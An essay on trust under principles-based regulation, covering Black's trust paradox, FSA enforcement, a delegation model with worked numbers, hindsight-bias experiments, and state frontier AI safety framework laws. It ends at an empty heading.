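# Trust between regulators and firms under principles-based regulation, and the record of frontier AI developers

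## Principles, judgment and the trust paradox

Principles-based regulation relies mainly on broad legal requirements, such as a duty to treat customers fairly or to manage catastrophic risk. Each firm judges how a requirement applies in a given case, and the firm and regulator work out its meaning over time through dialogue, supervision and enforcement. British financial regulators made the approach famous in the 2000s, and recent laws on the most capable AI models have a related design. The approach works only if the regulator can trust the firm's judgment and the firm can trust the regulator not to condemn a reasonable judgment afterwards. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black called this difficulty the trust paradox, because principles-based regulation can help to create trust but needs trust before it can work.

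*Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) drafts a stockbroker's duty to carry out customers' orders promptly in several ways. One draft is a detailed rule, a requirement precise enough that someone can check compliance with little judgment. It requires the broker to execute any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day, so an inspector needs only the time stamps and the broker has almost nothing to decide. Another draft is a principle, a requirement in broad terms that leaves the firm to judge what compliance requires. It tells the broker to treat customers fairly and pay due regard to their interests. The broker then has to decide whether a particular customer cares more about speed or price, and whether 9,000 thinly traded shares would fetch more if the sale took three days.

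A broker who obeys the one-day rule may serve that customer badly. A broker who wants to escape the rule can bundle small orders together until they pass the 10,000 mark, a manoeuvre that lawyers call creative compliance: keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The regulator can respond with definitions and exceptions, at the price of a much longer rule. Black and her co-authors, two lawyers at the firm Herbert Smith, rated the alternatives like this:

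| Draft of the duty | Ease of application | Fit with its purpose | Certainty | Room for creative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day rule | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Long rule with definitions and exceptions | Low | High | High | High |

A principle is certain to the extent that the broker, the regulator and any tribunal interpret it the same way, and nobody can tell from the wording alone whether they will. Black's 2008 paper is less favourable to detailed rules than this table is. She argued that past a certain point, extra precision creates gaps and inconsistencies, which reduce certainty.

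### Supervisors and enforcers

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, had eleven such principles. It also had a handbook of several thousand pages, so detailed rules remained under principles-based regulation. The approach changed how the FSA's supervisors, the staff who continuously watch and question firms, did their work. Under a programme called Treating Customers Fairly, they used a single principle to examine how firms designed, marketed and sold products and handled complaints, without writing new rules.

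Enforcement staff, by contrast, bring cases over suspected breaches and seek penalties. In 2005 the FSA took action against Citigroup, whose London traders had sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No detailed rule forbade the trades, so the FSA relied on two principles, on due care and on proper organisation and risk management. It fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits. Black thinks the case shows the great advantage of principles to a regulator, because rule-writers had never imagined this strategy. She had been less comfortable a year earlier, when she wrote with Hopper and Band. They noted that the FSA had read "skill, care and diligence" as an obligation not to disrupt orderly markets, and doubted that such an obligation would easily have survived a public consultation. Both assessments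 seem right. The FSA could act against conduct that plainly called for a response, but other banks learned that a general phrase might impose a duty nobody had spelled out.

The split between supervision and enforcement inside the regulator makes this harder for firms. A firm whose supervisor has accepted a practice still wants assurance that the enforcement division will not challenge the practice two years later. Black and colleagues therefore distinguished certainty, a shared understanding of what a rule means, from predictability, which means the regulator treats similar situations similarly. Firms can tolerate some uncertainty if they can predict that the regulator will respect a reasonable attempt to comply.

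### Four forms and seven paradoxes

People use the term "principles-based regulation" for different things, which causes some of the confusion about it. Black distinguished four forms. In the formal kind, principles appear in the rulebook. In the substantive kind, whatever the rulebook contains, the regulator discusses with firms what the rules mean, focuses on outcomes and firms' internal controls, and escalates penalties only when persuasion fails. Full principles-based regulation combines the two. Polycentric regulation adds others, such as trade associations and consultants, who help settle what the principles mean.

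The form of regulation does not always match its substance. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, so its securities commission instead changed how it monitored and enforced the existing law. Black cites research by David Kershaw showing that the American and British accounting provisions relevant to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, were almost identical, although people habitually described the British system as principles-based and the American one as rules-based.

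Black then listed seven paradoxes, by which she meant tendencies that pull against each other within the same regime:

1. Interpretation: general words acquire narrow official readings. The London Stock Exchange's junior market had no written minimum for the proportion of shares open to the public, yet the exchange's rule of thumb was 10 per cent.
2. Communication: plain wording makes the regulator's aims clearer, until speeches and guidance pile up and compliance staff comb each one for hints.
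3. Compliance: firms may choose their own methods, but when they are unsure what enforcers will accept they play safe, and consultants sell them much the same systems.
4. Supervision and enforcement: a principle that nobody enforces has no credibility, while harsh enforcement drives firms to demand detailed rules.
5. Internal management: a strong compliance department gains influence from the extra judgment calls, and a weak one sinks under them.
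6. Ethics: firms have room to ask what is right, but once they treat a possible misreading as a risk to manage, they may start asking what they can get away with.
7. Trust: the relationships that principles-based regulation can foster are the ones it needs in order to function.

Black thought that a return to detailed rules would not cure most of these, because timid regulators and weak compliance departments exist under every kind of rulebook. She called the trust paradox the ultimate one because she thought trust could help resolve many of the other six. Her case rests on argument and on close observation of a few regulators, above all the FSA. She noted that no detailed research yet existed on how firms had carried out Treating Customers Fairly.

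### Why trust has to come first

Black's account centres on what she calls a regulatory bargain, in which regulators and firms trust each other to do their share. Regulators state their aims clearly in principles and apply those principles predictably. Firms examine their own conduct and build processes that meet those aims in substance.

A bank deciding what fairness requires of a new savings product faces what Black calls interpretive risk, the chance that its reading of the principle will not match the regulator's. Hindsight bias and retrospective interpretation both make that risk worse. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. In retrospective interpretation, a regulator applies to past conduct a reading that the firm could not have known at the time.

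*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) describes two remedies available to the regulator. Guidance makes firms less likely to misread a principle, and a defence for firms that took proper care makes the consequences of a misreading less severe. But guidance soon defeats its own purpose, because enough of it amounts to a new rulebook. Black and colleagues reported that most firms treated FSA guidance as binding even though the FSA had stated that it was not. The regulator therefore has to rely heavily on a promise of restraint in enforcement, which officials may have to keep under political pressure and after customers have lost money. A bank that does not believe the promise will ask for precise instructions or sell only the most conventional products.

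The regulator has a similar problem, because its staff cannot sit in on every product meeting. If they doubt the bank's judgment, they will begin to prescribe what it must do, and the bank will lose its freedom to interpret the principle. Black concluded that without trust, principles-based regulation exists only in the rulebook.

### What trust means

Black leaves the word "trust" largely undefined. Here it means willingness to depend on another party's competence, candour and motives without being able to check them fully. A party can be trustworthy in one of these respects but not another. For example, a bank's staff may be able and truthful while their bonuses encourage them to make bad sales.

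Black documents how the FSA reconsidered its trust in firms' competence, candour and motives after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. To check competence, it began interviewing candidates for influential posts in financial firms. It held 332 interviews between October 2008 and January 2010 and rejected 25 applicants. On candour, its staff had tended to accept large firms' accounts of themselves, but now looked at how the firms' systems operated in practice. On motives, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

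Firms have the same three questions about regulators. They need supervisors who understand the business well enough to see why an unusual method might be sound, and published guidance that matches the tests officials use internally. They may also reasonably wonder whether an official is judging their conduct or sending a message to the industry, since regulators bring some cases partly to make an example of someone.

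Reliance is broader than trust. Black points out that every regulator relies on firms' internal management because it cannot be present in all of them all the time. A regulator can rely on a report even if it thinks poorly of the people who wrote it, provided an auditor would probably catch a false report and the fine would hurt. Trust covers what the regulator accepts without the protection of such checks and penalties. So a clean record under close inspection is good evidence that close inspection works, but weaker evidence of how the firm would behave with nobody watching.

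### A problem of starting

The trust paradox is that trust must exist before the thing that produces it. This is difficult but not contradictory, because trust comes in degrees and the trust required at the start is different from the trust that comes out at the end. A small amount of trust can support a small amount of discretion, and if both sides use it well, they have grounds for more. A borrower who needs a credit history to get a loan, and a loan to get a credit history, is in a similar position. People do get out of it, usually by starting with a small loan or finding a guarantor.

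Black's wording allows for this, because she wrote that the "core elements" of trust have to exist beforehand, not that all of it does. Black and colleagues went further in 2007, arguing that the rules partly create the relationship, so the FSA and firms could not settle in advance how much they trusted each other and would have to establish trust within the new regime.

British experience also suggests that principles-based regulation can start without friendly relations. The FSA's principles descended from ten that its predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, issued mainly to secure its authority over rival self-regulatory bodies. Treating Customers Fairly, which the FSA held up as a model of principles-based regulation, involved intrusive supervision, and firms had to produce management information to show that they were meeting its outcomes. This record is hard to reconcile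 with the strongest version of Black's claim, that principles-based regulation cannot operate at all without a high level of existing trust. Her claim is more convincing when applied to the full form of principles-based regulation, in which firms use their discretion freely and regulators let them.

The practical question is where the initial trust comes from. One answer is to give discretion only to some firms. Black draws on Robert Baldwin, another scholar of regulation, who argued that negotiation over principles suits firms that are well informed and well intentioned, while bright-line rules work better on those that are neither. That helps only if the regulator can already tell which firms are which. Another answer is to let firms choose, as international bank capital rules did by letting banks use either simple fixed requirements or their own risk models. Theorists of cooperation have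 also directly tested whether cooperation can begin with no trust at all.

### Laws that let AI developers write the standard

A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is a published document on how it will test for and respond to severe risks from those models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are framework laws. They require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the California duty, which covers ten topics, including cybersecurity, outside assessment and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and describes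 the safeguards it will then apply. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. The law therefore lets a developer revise a commitment but penalises it for breaching one still in force. The New York State Senate's bill text is nearly identical, though it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics.

Both states add detailed rules to this broad duty. In New York, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. In both states, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, which may go into the system card, the report on tests and safeguards released with the model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose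 AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, likewise has developers of the most advanced models write their own safety framework and decide what level of risk they will accept.

Legislators chose this form partly because the subject moves quickly and developers know the most about it. A California State Assembly committee argued in its analysis that regulation must keep pace with the technology, and described SB 53 as a light-touch measure, narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. Developers were also already publishing frameworks, so legislators could make an existing practice compulsory without inventing a technical standard. Political resistance also shaped the laws. According to a later Assembly analysis, California legislators addressed opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Morrison Foerster's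 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records that New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Both legislatures acknowledged that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

In one respect, these laws require more trust than the FSA's principles did. The FSA could tell a bank that its idea of fairness was wrong, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no general standard for whether a framework's thresholds or safeguards are adequate. New York has, however, given a new office in its financial regulator the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A developer faces a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, so one that makes few, vague promises runs less risk than one that makes many precise ones. The same hazard arose in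 finance, where the FSA penalised Deutsche Bank under rules that did not apply to it because the bank had adopted an internal policy of following them. Black and colleagues warned that treating voluntary standards this way could discourage firms from setting high ones.

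## When a supervisor should rely on a firm's judgment

A supervisor who lets a firm decide how to apply a principle relies on it to interpret the principle, choose the controls and, usually, notice failures first. If a law requires a bank to lend prudently but leaves the details to the bank, its managers decide what "prudently" means for a self-employed borrower with two good years and one bad one. They also choose the controls, such as income checks or a second signature on large loans, and their staff will usually be the first to notice when borrowers start missing payments.

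The supervisor still sees written policies, regular returns and whichever loan files its staff ask for, but not which loans a committee almost refused, the warning an analyst deleted from a draft, or how hard the head of sales pushed for approval. It has to judge the bank's competence, candour and motives mostly from indirect signs.

### How a firm's judgment can fail

Competence can fail even when a firm has good reason to get things right. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting the largest investment banks use their own risk models to decide how much capital to hold against losses. According to the legal scholar Cristie Ford, banks in this programme overvalued assets that were hard to sell, underestimated rare but severe losses and held too little capital. Some of this was self-serving, but the banks also failed to protect themselves, and Ford suspects groupthink,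 overconfidence and too much faith in numbers. If a supervisor had asked one of the banks' modellers for an opinion, the modeller might well have given an honest but wrong answer.

How candid firms are depends partly on how the regulator behaves. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a stocktake of supervisors' views, a former regulator explains that regulators need to trust firms to share information openly, and firms need to trust regulators to respond proportionately. A regulator that demands "heads on pikes" for every mistake will probably end up with a "catch me if you can" culture. The former regulator would therefore be more lenient with a firm that found a problem itself, fixed it and compensated customers than with one that needed the regulator to point it out. This is one official's experience, but a bank that is punished as severely for owning up as for getting caught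 has a clear incentive to keep quiet. The official also warns that a regulator who cares only about good relationships will deter nobody.

A firm's motives can be unreliable when others bear the losses from its decisions. Before 2008, banks bundled consumer loans into securities and sold them to investors, so the banks had little reason to care whether borrowers could repay. A supervisor cannot observe motives directly, but it can ask who loses money if the loans go bad.

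### A model of discretion

Economists have studied the same problem inside companies and governments with a model Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) summarises it as a principal leaving a decision to an agent who knows more but has somewhat different preferences. The principal can use that knowledge only by giving the agent discretion, which the agent will use to tilt decisions toward its own preferences. Here the supervisor is the principal and the bank is the agent.

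Suppose the decision is how much risk the bank takes. The right amount, θ, depends on circumstances that only the bank observes. The supervisor wants the bank to take exactly θ, but the bank always wants θ + b, where b is its bias. The supervisor's loss is the square of the gap between the risk the bank takes and θ, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

If the supervisor imposes one level of risk whatever the circumstances, the best it can do is to choose the average value of θ. Its expected loss is then the average squared distance of θ from its mean, which is the variance of θ. If it gives the bank full discretion, the bank overshoots by b every time and the loss is b². Full discretion therefore beats the fixed rule when

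b² < Var(θ).

The bank's motives determine the left side. The right side measures how much circumstances vary, and so how much the bank's knowledge is worth.

For example, let θ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let b be 0.2. The expected loss under the fixed rule is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Under full discretion it is b², or 0.04. The supervisor therefore does better by deferring to a bank it knows is biased than by imposing a uniform rule, as long as b is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.29.

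The supervisor can do better still by letting the bank choose freely up to a limit. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that the best limit in this setting is 1 − b, and that even a randomised scheme cannot improve on it. In the example the limit is 0.8. It starts to bind when θ passes 0.6, because the bank would then like to take more than 0.8. Across all the cases from 0.6 to 1, the right amount of risk averages 0.8, so the limit is correct on average wherever it has any effect. The expected loss is

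(1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

where (1 − 2b)b² comes from the cases in which the bank chooses freely and 2b³/3 from those in which the limit binds. With b at 0.2 this gives 0.029.

A supervisor might instead ask the bank about its circumstances and decide for itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating is better than asking as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A bank that wants more risk will exaggerate how much risk is safe, so the supervisor will discount what it hears. In the example, the bank can credibly convey only whether θ is above or below 0.1. The supervisor then sets risk at 0.55 if θ is above and 0.05 if it is below, and its expected loss is 0.061, about 50% more than under full discretion.

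The same calculations for other levels of bias give these expected losses:

| Bank's bias (b) | Fixed rule | Bank reports, supervisor decides | Full discretion | Discretion up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

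At a bias of 0.3 or 0.4, full discretion is worse than the fixed rule, but discretion with a limit is still better than either. So if a supervisor finds that a firm is too biased for full discretion, it should usually tighten the limit before it considers taking the decision away. More generally, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) found in *Relational Delegation* that when the bias is small, such limits are optimal for almost all common distributions of circumstances.

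People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the model predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, had "managers" choose among three projects when only "workers" knew which was best. In three of four possible situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, and the worker's favourite paid the reverse. Managers could either hear a message from the worker and decide for themselves, or delegate the choice and rule out some projects. Those who delegated imposed tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely, as theory predicts. But managers often kept the decision for themselves, and they did not become reliably more willing to delegate as interests converged.

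The workers' messages were more truthful than the main theoretical predictions allowed. Workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted. This is somewhat encouraging for supervisors, but a firm's long record of accurate reports on uncontroversial matters may be a poor guide to what it will report when the truth would hurt its interests.

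### What the model leaves out

The bank in the model knows its circumstances perfectly. If its estimates also contain errors unrelated to its bias, the variance of those errors adds to the loss from discretion. With b at 0.2, the fixed rule does better than full discretion once the bank's typical error exceeds about 0.21. But extra expertise does not always help the supervisor. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) showed in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that when the bias is neither small nor very large, there is always some less expert agent who would serve the principal better than a fully informed one.

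The model also assumes that the bank spends nothing to learn the facts. Ball and Gao changed this assumption and found a further argument for discretion, because an agent with little say over a decision has little reason to investigate it. When the bias is small, the principal should also forbid the option that the agent would choose without investigating, which gives the agent more reason to investigate. Under some conditions the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because their uninformed choices then differ and the principal can forbid the agent's without forbidding its own. The bias has to be very small, however. In a version of the uniform example, the ideal bias never exceeds about 0.045.

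A more serious omission is that real supervisors do not know b. Suppose half of all banks have no bias and the other half have a bias of 0.4. The average bias is still 0.2, but the average loss under full discretion rises to 0.080, almost as much as under the fixed rule, because squaring the errors gives the most biased banks so much weight. Limiting every bank to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.045. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a principal who dislikes large errors strongly enough should offer every agent the same limit, rather than try to sort them by offering different terms. This is a reason to doubt Robert Baldwin's suggestion that regulators reserve flexible principles for well-intentioned firms, unless regulators have an independent way to identify those firms.

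The model also covers a single decision, so neither side learns anything about the other. It assumes that the bank never secretly breaks the limit and that the supervisor cannot impose fines. It measures losses as squared errors, so excessive caution counts as just as bad as excessive risk. That may be tolerable for an ordinary loan book, but where the worst outcome is a catastrophe, it makes discretion look better than it is, and the right limit would be lower than 1 − b.

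Finally, the supervisor in the model keeps its word and never punishes a choice within the range it has permitted. Alonso and Matouschek, quoting earlier work by other economists, point out that delegated powers in real organisations are "loaned, not owned". An agent who expects to be overruled will act strategically, and the superior loses some of the benefit of the agent's knowledge. Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A regulator cannot give up its power to object, so firms will care a great deal about how it uses that power.

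### Principles without sceptical oversight

The model's supervisor can at least enforce its limits, but before the financial crisis some regulators gave firms wide discretion and then hardly watched how they used it. Ford, who had studied principles-based securities law for a Canadian government panel, argued soon after the crisis that this neglect was the real mistake. On her account, regulators, firms and others work out what a principle means by continually arguing about it. When the regulator stops taking part, firms interpret the principle alone and in their own favour, and what people still call principles-based regulation becomes self-regulation.

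For example, seven staff oversaw five large investment banks in the SEC's capital programme, and they did not complete any inspections in the eighteen months to September 2008. They also approved changes to capital requirements before finishing full inspections. Ford thought the programme was contradictory. The SEC relied on the banks' models because the banks knew far more about their own risks, but it skipped the audits and close supervision that would have narrowed that gap in knowledge. She concluded that principles-based regulation needs more staff than these regulators had, reliable information from firms, experts who can test that information, and officials confident enough to disbelieve it. She also wanted regulators to listen to people outside the industry, because officials who share the industry's outlook are likely to overlook the same problems.

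Ford defended principles themselves by noting that the United States had relied more on detailed rules than Britain and had fared no better. Lord Turner barely mentioned principles-based regulation in the official British review of the crisis. He blamed the assumptions that markets mostly correct themselves and that senior managers are best placed to control risk. The Financial Services Authority had made both assumptions before it lost confidence in its own approach.

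This defence is persuasive about what happened, but it understates a weakness of principles. If they work only under a well-staffed and sceptical regulator, they are likely to fail during a boom, when regulators tend to lose both staff and scepticism. Ford partly conceded this when discussing bank capital. Canadian banks, which had to keep their assets below a fairly low multiple of their capital, came through the crisis comparatively well. She recommended keeping simple limits of this kind until regulators can run something more flexible.

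Her recommendation resembles the limit in the delegation model, but it also gives a reason for limits that is missing from the model, which treats a firm's bias as constant. Ford describes interpretations that drift towards more risk when nobody pushes back. In the earlier example, if a bank's bias rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a fixed rule becomes better than full discretion, and a supervisor who does not inspect the bank will not know that its bias has changed.

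### The case for starting with principles in AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin regulating frontier AI mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and move towards detailed rules as good practices emerge. Meanwhile, regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise. Close oversight could include requiring developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before releasing the system. It could even include having some regulators work permanently in developers' offices.

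Schuett and colleagues stated seven assumptions behind their argument, most of which fit the delegation model well. They assumed that the risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These conditions make a developer's knowledge more valuable and a fixed rule more likely to be wrong. But they also assumed that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, because competition pushes them to spend too little on safety. They admitted that it is unclear whether this favours principles or detailed rules, since developers with bad incentives might interpret a principle to suit themselves but might also game a detailed rule.

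The remaining assumptions are that regulators, despite limited expertise and information, can judge a developer's practices better than they could prescribe them, and that the few large companies at the frontier can cope with some legal uncertainty. The first matters most. Assessing a safety case is surely easier than writing a complete safety standard, but a regulator who cannot recognise a bad safety case is in much the same position as the seven SEC staff with the banks' risk models. Schuett and colleagues wrote that regulators had, or would soon have, some of the necessary expertise and could ask outside specialists for the rest, though this was partly a forecast for the most technical questions.

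After reviewing nine safety practices, they thought that requirements for reporting ordinary software vulnerabilities and marking AI-generated material could already be fairly specific, with regulators or standard-setting bodies working out the details. They preferred broader requirements for preventing misuse and controlling training data because the best methods were still changing. They would favour more rules overall if adequate safety measures already existed, if universities or others could improve them as well as developers can, and if legal certainty were a central aim. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later adding a more principles-based approach.

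Some of what Schuett and colleagues recommended is now law. The closest match is the European Union's AI Act, which legislators passed before the proposal appeared. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order that had imposed reporting requirements on future frontier systems. California and New York have since passed framework laws, but these leave out the general duty to keep risk acceptable that Schuett and colleagues put first.

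The two states have also provided less oversight than the proposal called for, because both laws depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. New York's new rule-making office could become the expert regulator Schuett and colleagues had in mind if the state gives it enough specialists. For now, both states have given developers almost full discretion, along with a duty to disclose how they use it. In the delegation model, this makes sense only if the developers' bias is small, but Schuett and colleagues assumed that developers' incentives would not match the public interest.

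## Why firms fear being judged by hindsight

When a firm has discretion, a regulator may later judge its decision by how it turned out, a risk that a detailed rule would have spared it. Suppose a bank has a duty to lend prudently and wants to assess applicants from their spending records instead of their payslips. Its staff test the new method, estimate a 5% chance that it will approve many people who cannot repay, and decide that the benefits justify the risk. The method fails, and an enforcement official who has read letters from borrowers losing their homes must then decide whether the bank was prudent to adopt it.

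The official should consider only what the bank knew, or ought to have known, when it made the choice. A 5% risk comes true for one in twenty of the firms that estimate it correctly, so the failure alone cannot show that the bank's estimate was wrong. The duty to lend prudently also didn't specify how small the chance of failure had to be. The official therefore has to reconstruct the risk as it looked beforehand and then decide whether a prudent bank would have taken it. Knowing about the harm can distort both judgments. Firms also worry about retrospective interpretation of the duty, but hindsight bias could lead an official to condemn the bank even if everyone had always agreed on what prudence meant.

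### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some were also told which outcome had occurred, though for most of them this was false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told an outcome also changed how students weighed the evidence. Those told that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than those told that the Gurkhas had won.

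Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, which is roughly what the law requires of an official. Their probabilities were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Attempts to repeat the 80-student experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect among 890 participants, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. But Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled estimate was only 0.12. FORRT's online replication atlas lists another failure, from 2024. The effect may therefore be much weaker than Fischhoff originally reported, at least for short passages about events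 that mean little to the reader.

When a verdict depends on whether a probability exceeds a threshold, even a modest change in that probability can reverse it. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The students learned that a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10% a year. This is a version of the cost-benefit test that American courts often use for negligence.

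One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before anything had happened, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. The others heard nearly the same testimony as a trial, after the city had declined to hire anyone and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of those not warned about hindsight, 58% found the city liable for negligence, although three-quarters of the first group would have made the same choice as the city.

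These were students deciding alone, without instructions on the burden of proof, and a trial, unlike a planning hearing, may lead people to look for someone to blame. But The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, describes a similar gap in a 1999 study by Hastie and colleagues. Some participants decided whether a railway should keep running despite an order to stop, while others judged it after a train had crashed and spilled toxic chemicals. In the first group, 33% would have stopped the trains, while 67% of the second group called the company negligent.

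The drawbridge students were given an exact threshold, but an official enforcing a principle must also decide how much risk was tolerable, and it is easy to set that level lower once the harm is known.

### Judges, auditors and insolvency specialists

Professional training gives some protection against hindsight bias, but the evidence on how much is inconsistent. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) that American federal magistrate judges were prone to it. In later work, the same researchers found that judges could ignore the outcome of a police search when deciding whether the police had had good reason for it. In an experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, professional judges assessed a criminal case. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more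 often.

Administrative law judges are a closer match for regulators, because they work for government agencies and usually specialise in one field. In *The "Hidden Judiciary"* (2009), Guthrie and colleagues gave 39 of them a complaint that a toy shop guard had detained a 14-year-old boy because the boy was black. In one version the boy turned out to have a game cartridge in his coat, and in the other he did not. The guard could not have known either way when he acted. When the boy had nothing, 64% of the judges found discrimination, compared with 29% when he had the cartridge. The sample is very small, and the researchers accept that the cartridge might reasonably have affected how much the judges believed the boy.

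Auditors face a similar problem because people examine their work most closely after a company collapses. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, cite experiments by Lowe and Reckers (1994) and Kadous (2000) in which knowing the outcome biased jurors' views of whether an auditor had been negligent. They also cite evidence that the bias grows with the severity of the harm, which is discouraging for any regime meant to prevent catastrophes.

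*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger experiment with people who investigate failed companies for a living. It analysed answers from 633 European insolvency professionals, mostly lawyers and practitioners. All of them read about a struggling company whose new chief executive had proposed a risky rescue plan, and about half also read that the company had gone bankrupt.

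| Judgment | Outcome unknown | Bankruptcy known |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan would end in bankruptcy | 48% | 52% |
| How bad the plan was (1 to 11) | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| The chief executive's legal responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The professionals' estimates of the chance of bankruptcy shifted by only 0.20 standard deviations, compared with averages of 0.35 and 0.39 in two reviews of earlier research. But their opinion of the plan fell by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. It should worry firms more than the small shift in the estimates, because an official could accurately recall that bankruptcy had looked about as likely as not and still think worse of the person who took the risk.

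None of these experiments tested a regulator's enforcement staff applying a broad principle. They may do better than the participants, since they have months to study a case and can read what the firm wrote at the time. More experienced administrative law judges seemed less swayed by the outcome, though the trend was not statistically significant. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found the bias in a group of 52 novices who rated an offender's risk of reoffending but not in a group of 49 professionals, though a study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

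Other differences suggest that hindsight bias is stronger in real investigations than in experiments. Experimenters give both groups the same evidence, whereas investigators collect theirs after the harm and look for whatever explains it. Regulators may also face public anger and questions about why they noticed nothing themselves, which makes it convenient to conclude that the firm should have seen the problem coming. Hindsight probably does affect regulators' decisions in close cases, but these experiments don't show how often.

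### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome does little. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average distortion from 10.8 points to 9.2, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn a third group of students that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and ask them to think of how events might have gone differently. In that group, 56% held the city liable, against 58% without the warning. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. In recent work, however, Weber and colleagues found that simply raising awareness of the bias helped their novices, and Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022) describes an instruction to jurors as promising.

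Making people write down their reasoning seems to help more. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, the earlier experiments that succeeded had required participants to write down reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or facts that supported those outcomes. In their own experiment, the judge only asked the students to imagine such outcomes. The written exercises reduced the bias but did not remove it. A regulator could similarly have an investigator write the best case for the firm's choice, using only documents that predate the harm.

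The only complete cure for hindsight bias is to hide the outcome from whoever judges the decision. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn what happened, but jurors would surely guess there had been an accident. Officials would have the same problem, because they usually start an investigation in response to harm.

### Schwarcz's principles paradox

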